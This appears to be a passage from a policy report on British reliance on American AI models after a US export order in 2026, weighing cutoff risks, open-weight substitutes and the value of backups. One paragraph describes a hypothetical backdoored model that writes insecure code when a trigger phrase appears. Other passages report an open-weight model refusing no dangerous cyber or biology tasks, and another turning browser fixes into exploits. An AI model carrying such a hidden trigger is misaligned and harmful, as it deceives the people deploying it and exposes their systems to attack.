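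If a tariff cost British exporters more than the roughly £800m a year that the tax raises, ministers would have a financial reason to consider dropping the tax. They might keep it anyway, because giving in once may invite further demands. The US government is much more likely to influence British policy by threatening tariffs than by cutting off British customers, because the threat costs American technology companies nothing, while a cutoff would lose them revenue.

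The suspended Technology Prosperity Deal is a milder case. Talks on it stalled, reportedly in part because of disagreements over online safety and tax. While its laws were in dispute, Britain lost some of the cooperation it had been counting on, but no service it was already using.

US pressure could also limit Britain's access to alternatives. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that the United States has reportedly considered restricting its own citizens' use of Chinese open-weight models. If it persuaded its allies to do the same, Washington could control access to both the American AI a country used every day and the Chinese model it kept in reserve.

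None of these disputes caused the June order. Washington's stated reasons concerned Anthropic and cyber security, and the order treated Britain no worse than any other foreign country. There is no public evidence that the United States has threatened to withhold AI to change a British law. Ministers would be unwise to assume that it never will, but they should not treat the June order as an example of such a threat.

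### Why a deliberate cut-off is unlikely

Matthias Bauer, director of the European Centre for International Political Economy, a think tank, told the House of Lords Library's sources that he was "highly sceptical" that Trump would use a digital kill switch against Europe or Britain. American companies would be among the first to suffer. The June order left Anthropic unable to sell its best product only days after the company had filed for a stock-market flotation, hoping for a valuation of $1 trillion.

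The order also divided Trump's supporters. Sacks defended the White House in the first days, but by the end of June he was warning that America would depart from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). More than 80 cyber-security leaders, some from large firms such as Nvidia, asked the government to drop the controls. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* reported that when the Chinese company Moonshot released a strong new model that summer, Sacks argued that the rest of the world would not follow American rules if America held itself back.

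A longer ban might also permanently damage America's position. Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI with satellite navigation. The possibility that the United States might deny others its GPS signal persuaded Europe to pay for its own system, Galileo, while Russia and China invested in theirs. That precedent gives American officials a good reason to keep foreign customers happy.

These are strong arguments that the United States would not deliberately cut Britain off for long, and the quick reversal supports them. They apply less well to what happened in June, which required no hostility to Britain. Officials worried about one model, distrusted the company that made it, and chose an order that covered everyone without an American passport or the right to live in the United States. As Mishcon de Reya put it, a domestic legal or political dispute in the United States is enough to interrupt access.

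Being an ally is therefore less useful than it sounds. Key cites *Europe 2031*, a report by European researchers and investors, which expects Britain to be in the top group if America ever ranks countries for access to AI, because the two countries share intelligence. That could help Britain under a planned system, but it did not help on a Friday night when officials had not ranked countries at all. British MPs drew a similar lesson in a report that criticised the government's "opportunistic approach" to international agreements on science and technology, as described in Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’*.

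The next order could also be harder to reverse. In June Anthropic had to cut off its American customers too, so powerful people in the United States wanted the models back. Lawyers are now advising companies to find out which of their users are foreign. If AI companies build reliable nationality checks, a future order could leave Americans unaffected, and there would be much less pressure in Washington to lift it. Anthropic already divided users this way on a small scale when it first offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations.

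More short interruptions and delays to the newest models seem quite likely, since Washington imposed both within a month and kept the power to do so again. A ban on all American AI in Britain seems very unlikely while the two countries remain allies. But a ban would harm Britain far more than interruptions or delays, so ministers can reasonably prepare for one even if they don't expect it.

### Whether Britain lost sovereignty in a crisis

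Bracken told City AM that institutions "rarely lose sovereignty in a crisis" and usually give it away through reasonable decisions. What happened in June seems at first to be a counterexample. British customers could use a model on Friday afternoon and lost access to it that night, without having made any decision in between.

One episode cannot disprove a claim that something rarely happens, and Fable 5 was back in less than three weeks. It is also debatable whether Britain lost any sovereignty, because Washington could have issued the same letter in May if the models had existed. The order revealed that Britain already lacked control, largely because of years of choices about what to fund and buy. This is close to Bracken's view.

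His explanation fits the order itself less well. Lock-in takes time, and nobody had adapted much to a three-day-old model, yet everyone in Britain lost access to it. An organisation with the excellent contracts and skilled staff his book recommends would have lost access too. But on Saturday morning it could have moved its work to an older model while a less careful organisation was still finding out what had broken.

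The same order would do more harm if it came a year after a model's release and also covered older models. By then some employers would have built products around the model, and others would have let go of the staff who used to do its work. Each decision might look sensible at the time, but together they would determine how much harm an order from Washington could do.

Trade pressure fits Bracken's description better than the events of June do. A government could soften an online-safety rule to avoid a tariff, later drop a tax to revive a technology agreement, and defend both decisions on their merits. It might end up with less control over its own laws without ever facing a night like 12 June.

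## Whether substitutes would be good enough, and what they would cost

When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026, its customers could go back to the company's older models. If Washington restricted every American model, they would need a non-American replacement. Britain could train its own frontier model, run an open-weight model in British data centres, or keep a second foreign supplier ready. A second supplier is by far the cheapest option, but an American one would not help, because the restriction would cover it too.

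### What a British frontier model would cost

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimates Anthropic's total expenses in 2025 at $9.7bn, based on press reports of the company's projections. That includes $4.1bn for the computing used to develop and train models, and $2.7bn for running them for customers.

Those figures are already out of date. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10bn on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Josh You finds in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's compute spending is growing more slowly than Anthropic's, tripling each year. Even so, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50bn on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI.

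In September, British technology executives requested £20bn (about $27bn) over five years, a little over half of what OpenAI expects to spend on compute this year. The yearly average of £4bn would cover about seven weeks of Anthropic's spending at its autumn rate.

This comparison is slightly unfair to the executives, because the American companies spend a lot on serving customers, and a British model kept for emergencies would have few customers. If all £4bn went on training, it would cover Anthropic's training bill for 2025. But if that bill has grown as fast as Anthropic's total compute spending, it is now about $16bn a year, or three times the British sum.

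Britain's public computers are even further behind. Isambard-AI has about 5,400 Nvidia chips, each roughly as powerful as an H100, the chip researchers use as a unit of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind had the equivalent of 1 million to 2.5 million H100s in late 2025, which is 180 to 460 times as many. The government's planned £750m supercomputer won't change this much. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38bn. At that price, £750m would pay for about 27 megawatts, while OpenAI had 1,900 megawatts in 2025.

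However, Chinese companies have got close to the frontier with much less. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, compared with 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5, released less than six months earlier. Epoch AI roughly estimates that Moonshot used about an eleventh as much computation as OpenAI to train its model. A British company with £4bn a year might therefore be able to stay within some months of the leaders, if it could hire the right people.

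But Moonshot publishes its models' parameters, so Britain can already download a model of that quality for free. A British model would need other benefits to justify its cost: the government could find out what went into it and would have more say over whether it had a successor. Williamson seems to accept this reasoning, since he told the *Guardian* that the Turing Institute could be ambitious "without trying to copy what frontier labs are doing", as Stan reports.

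A British developer might not be independent of foreign companies either. *Anthropic's Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of 'sovereign AI' Strategies* (Chandler, 2026) reports that the British laboratory Ineffable Intelligence has agreed to use Google's cloud to develop its models.

### How far open-weight models trail

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones. He takes an open-weight model's score on an index of AI progress, finds the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high, and counts the days between the two releases. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's parameters on 4 November.

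By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because nobody had published a better open-weight model in the 29 days since. It will keep growing by a day each day until somebody does, so "three months behind" depends partly on when Raschka calculated it. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had by then reached 368.

The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. It scored 323, and the first closed model to reach that level was Fable 5. Since 1 December, anyone in Britain has been able to download an American model that is about as good, on this index, as the one Britain lost in June.

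Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines the results of many standard tests into one scale, and a separate version covers cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used the cybersecurity version to compare GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with OpenAI's models. GLM-5.3 scored 160 in October. GPT-5.4, released in March, scored 157, and GPT-5.5, released in April, scored 162.

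The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports the institute's own tests of two slightly older Chinese models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum post, compares results on 17 benchmarks, eight of which have private questions.

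| Source | What it measured | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, December 2026 | 3 months (6 for the best American model) |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| AI Security Institute | Cybersecurity, 2026 | 4–7 months (6–10 for most of 2025) |
| Epoch AI | Visual reasoning, September 2026 | About 7 months |
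| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

The private benchmarks are probably the better guide to real work. Developers can train a model for a public test, sometimes by accident, because the questions and answers are on the internet. Epoch AI also gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that no model reliably met Epoch AI's standards and that the open-weight ones struggled even with well-defined tasks. They also warn that some of the cybersecurity scores come from only a few tests.

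A department planning a backup should therefore expect it to be more than half a year behind the model it replaces. Raschka adds that AI companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. That matters for judging who leads in AI, but much less for a British hospital, which could not use those models anyway.

### Which public services would notice

For many tasks, a model from half a year ago is good enough. When the government introduced its Humphrey tools in January 2025, one of OpenAI's main models was GPT-4o, which scores 129 on Epoch AI's index. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that Moonshot released in April 2026, scores 152. If a model from early 2025 could sort consultation replies and take minutes, today's open-weight models almost certainly can. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that companies will increasingly use open models for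 this kind of repetitive work.

The gap matters more when an agent has to complete many steps without help. If processing a housing-benefit claim takes 20 steps and one mistake spoils the result, a model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will finish about 82 per cent of claims correctly. One that is right 98 per cent of the time will finish only 67 per cent correctly. The two models might look almost identical in a short demonstration, but a council would need nearly twice as many staff to correct the weaker one's mistakes.

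Defending computer networks is harder still, because the defender's model has to compete with the attacker's. In a test described in Epoch AI's collection, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser that users had not yet received into working attacks on six versions, at about $1,000 each. Criminals can download the same model. A defender who lost access to the best American models would have to use models that everyone else already had, while some attackers might have better ones. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that an earlier version, GLM-5.2, was "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

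Public-facing services would also need extra safeguards. The nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 a set of tasks involving cyber attacks and potentially dangerous biology, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A council that put such a model on its website would have to filter questions and answers itself. This is possible, but a commercial supplier would normally do much of that work.

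### Where European models stand

A European model would avoid reliance on both Washington and Beijing. The best-known European developer is the French company Mistral, which has published the parameters of several of its models. But neither Raschka nor Epoch AI names a European model among the leaders. Kimi K3.1 Pro leads all open-weight models on Raschka's index, so any European open-weight model must be at least three months behind the best closed models and may be much further behind.

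That would rule out a European model for some network defence, but not for the garden-waste chatbot. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of the leading models within a year or less. A European model a year behind the best could still be better than anything the British government was using when it first introduced AI tools. Public bodies that care where a model comes from could test a European one on their own tasks before assuming that they need a Chinese one.

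### Depending on a Chinese developer

Moonshot cannot recall a downloaded copy of Kimi. A British data centre can run the copy without connecting to Moonshot, so no data needs to go to China. That makes it much safer for confidential work than Moonshot's online service, which runs on the company's own systems.

It is less certain that the next version will be published. Chinese companies already keep some models to themselves, including Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, and they have a commercial reason to do so more often. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI. If Moonshot stopped publishing parameters, British users could keep their copy, but they would fall another year behind the frontier every year unless somebody else published a better model. That would be tolerable for an emergency reserve, but not for a service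 that has to keep up with the latest attacks.

A model may also have flaws that its users cannot find. A developer could train it to write insecure code when a request contains a particular phrase, and a buyer who didn't know the phrase might test the model for months without finding the problem. There is no public evidence that Moonshot has done this, but nobody can rule it out by inspecting the model's three trillion parameters. The sensible precaution is to limit what the model can do, for instance by letting it draft a decision on a benefit claim but not send the money.

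Developers of open models also make choices for their users. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working attacks and deliberately reduced it before release. This was responsible, but a British team that wanted to use the model to test its own defences would get the weaker version. The team could retrain the model if it had the skill and the chips.

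A department that ran its own model would still depend on foreign chips. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) gives the model's size as three trillion parameters. At one byte each, the parameters take up 3,000 gigabytes of memory, which requires at least 38 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Those chips will probably come from Nvidia. An export ban would stop Britain from buying more in a crisis, so the department has to secure them beforehand.

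Ergo is smaller, at about 1.1 trillion parameters, and would fit on 14 such chips. Having it would also protect Britain against any American attempt to persuade allies to give up Chinese models. Storing a copy costs almost nothing, so the government could keep both.

### What a working fallback needs

Moving to a second supplier is easy only for customers who have prepared, most simply by using a common interface. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) describes trying the new model on its first day with a command he had written two months earlier for any service that accepts requests in OpenAI's format. He had to supply only a new address, password and model name.

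The backup model's answers also have to be right. The council could keep 500 old benefit claims with the correct decisions, run them through the backup every month, and store separate instructions for each model. It would then know in advance which kinds of claim the backup gets wrong. Without these tests, it would have to either stop the service during a crisis or trust a model it had never checked.

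The council also needs access to its data, because the backup model will have nothing to work on if the claims, the search index and the record of past decisions are all in one company's cloud and that company fails. Chandler quotes Mark Boost, Civo's chief executive, on the "punitive" fees that providers charge customers for taking data out. Boost also says that the government gives 90 per cent of its cloud spending to the big American providers. He has a commercial interest in changing that, but storing a regular copy of the data elsewhere is still good advice.

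Switching to a substitute requires someone who knows the passwords and has permission to change a live service. The June order came late on a Friday night, when few council offices have anyone like that on duty. A department could cheaply test how long a switch would take by turning off its main model one afternoon and timing how long staff take to recover.

The main supplier's contract should require it to return data in a usable format, help with the move and stop charging for a service it cannot provide. The second supplier should promise capacity, because if a government order removed one large AI company from the market, all its customers would turn to the others at once, and those without reserved capacity might have to wait.

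### Shocks that a second supplier does not cover

A second American supplier protects against a technical fault, a bankruptcy, a sudden price rise or an order aimed at a single company, but not against an order that binds every American company. In June the US government restricted new models from both OpenAI and Anthropic.

Two suppliers can also fail together if they depend on the same infrastructure. Anthropic, for example, sells its models through Amazon's cloud, and a department might run its own application there too. An Amazon failure would stop the application whichever model it was using. A British company that resells an American model is no better as a backup, because it still depends on the American supplier.

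### What a backup is worth

Suppose a government service produces benefits worth £1m a day. An outage of 19 days, about as long as the June suspension, would cost £19m. If the chance of such an outage is 5 per cent a year, the expected loss is £0.95m a year, so the department should pay no more than that each year for a backup that works perfectly.

Many services would not stop completely. If staff could do the most urgent half of the work by hand, the backup would be worth half as much. The table shows the most it would be worth paying for the backup in other cases.

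| Chance of a 19-day outage each year | Whole service lost | Half lost | A tenth lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | £0.19m | £0.10m | £0.02m |
| 5% | £0.95m | £0.48m | £0.10m |
| 10% | £1.90m | £0.95m | £0.19m |
| 20% | £3.80m | £1.90m | £0.38m |

No backup works perfectly. Suppose a second American supplier takes two days to bring into use and then restores 90 per cent of the service. It would save £15.3m in each outage, which is worth about £0.77m a year if the chance of an outage is 5 per cent a year. But if half of all outages come from orders that cover every American company, the second supplier would be useless in those, and its value would fall to £0.38m a year.

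An open-weight model in a British data centre might restore only 70 per cent of the service, but it would work in every outage and be worth about £0.6m a year. It is therefore the more valuable backup, despite being weaker, and remains so as long as more than about two in nine outages affect all American suppliers.

An open-weight model also costs more to keep as a backup than a second commercial supplier does. The supplier charges mainly for use, so in a normal year the department pays for little except tests and rehearsals. An open-weight model needs chips all year. If each chip costs £2 an hour to rent, another invented figure, keeping 14 for Ergo would cost about £0.25m a year and would be worthwhile. Keeping 38 for Kimi K3.1 Pro would cost £0.67m, slightly more than the backup is worth, so it would be worthwhile only if Kimi did the job noticeably better or the chips were used for other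 work in normal times. A national supercomputer, for example, could run research projects most of the year and give priority to public services in an emergency.

Long contracts for this capacity would probably be a mistake. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47 per cent every quarter since 2023, or thirteenfold a year. Even if the fall slowed a lot, a department that needed only today's quality could expect to pay much less for it next year.

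The probability is the least reliable number in the calculation, because one order in June is too little history to estimate it from, and that order would not have interrupted a service that used an established model. The length of the outage matters just as much. A one-in-200 chance of losing the service for a whole year means an expected loss of £1.8m a year, nearly twice that from the 19-day outage, although staff would find ways to cope as the months passed.

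By the same arithmetic, a British frontier model is hard to justify as insurance alone. If AI eventually raised British output by 1 per cent, a year without it would cost about £30bn. Even if the British model completely replaced the American ones, spending £4bn a year on it would make sense only if the chance of a year-long ban were above 13 per cent a year. If free open-weight models could already replace 70 per cent of what was lost, the British model would save only the other £9bn, and the chance would have to exceed 44 per cent.

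These thresholds would be lower if AI added more to output, or if employers had dismissed so many experienced staff that losing AI left them worse off than before they adopted it. The executives also had aims beyond insurance in their letter, and Britain would need some of the infrastructure they asked for to run a downloaded model at all.
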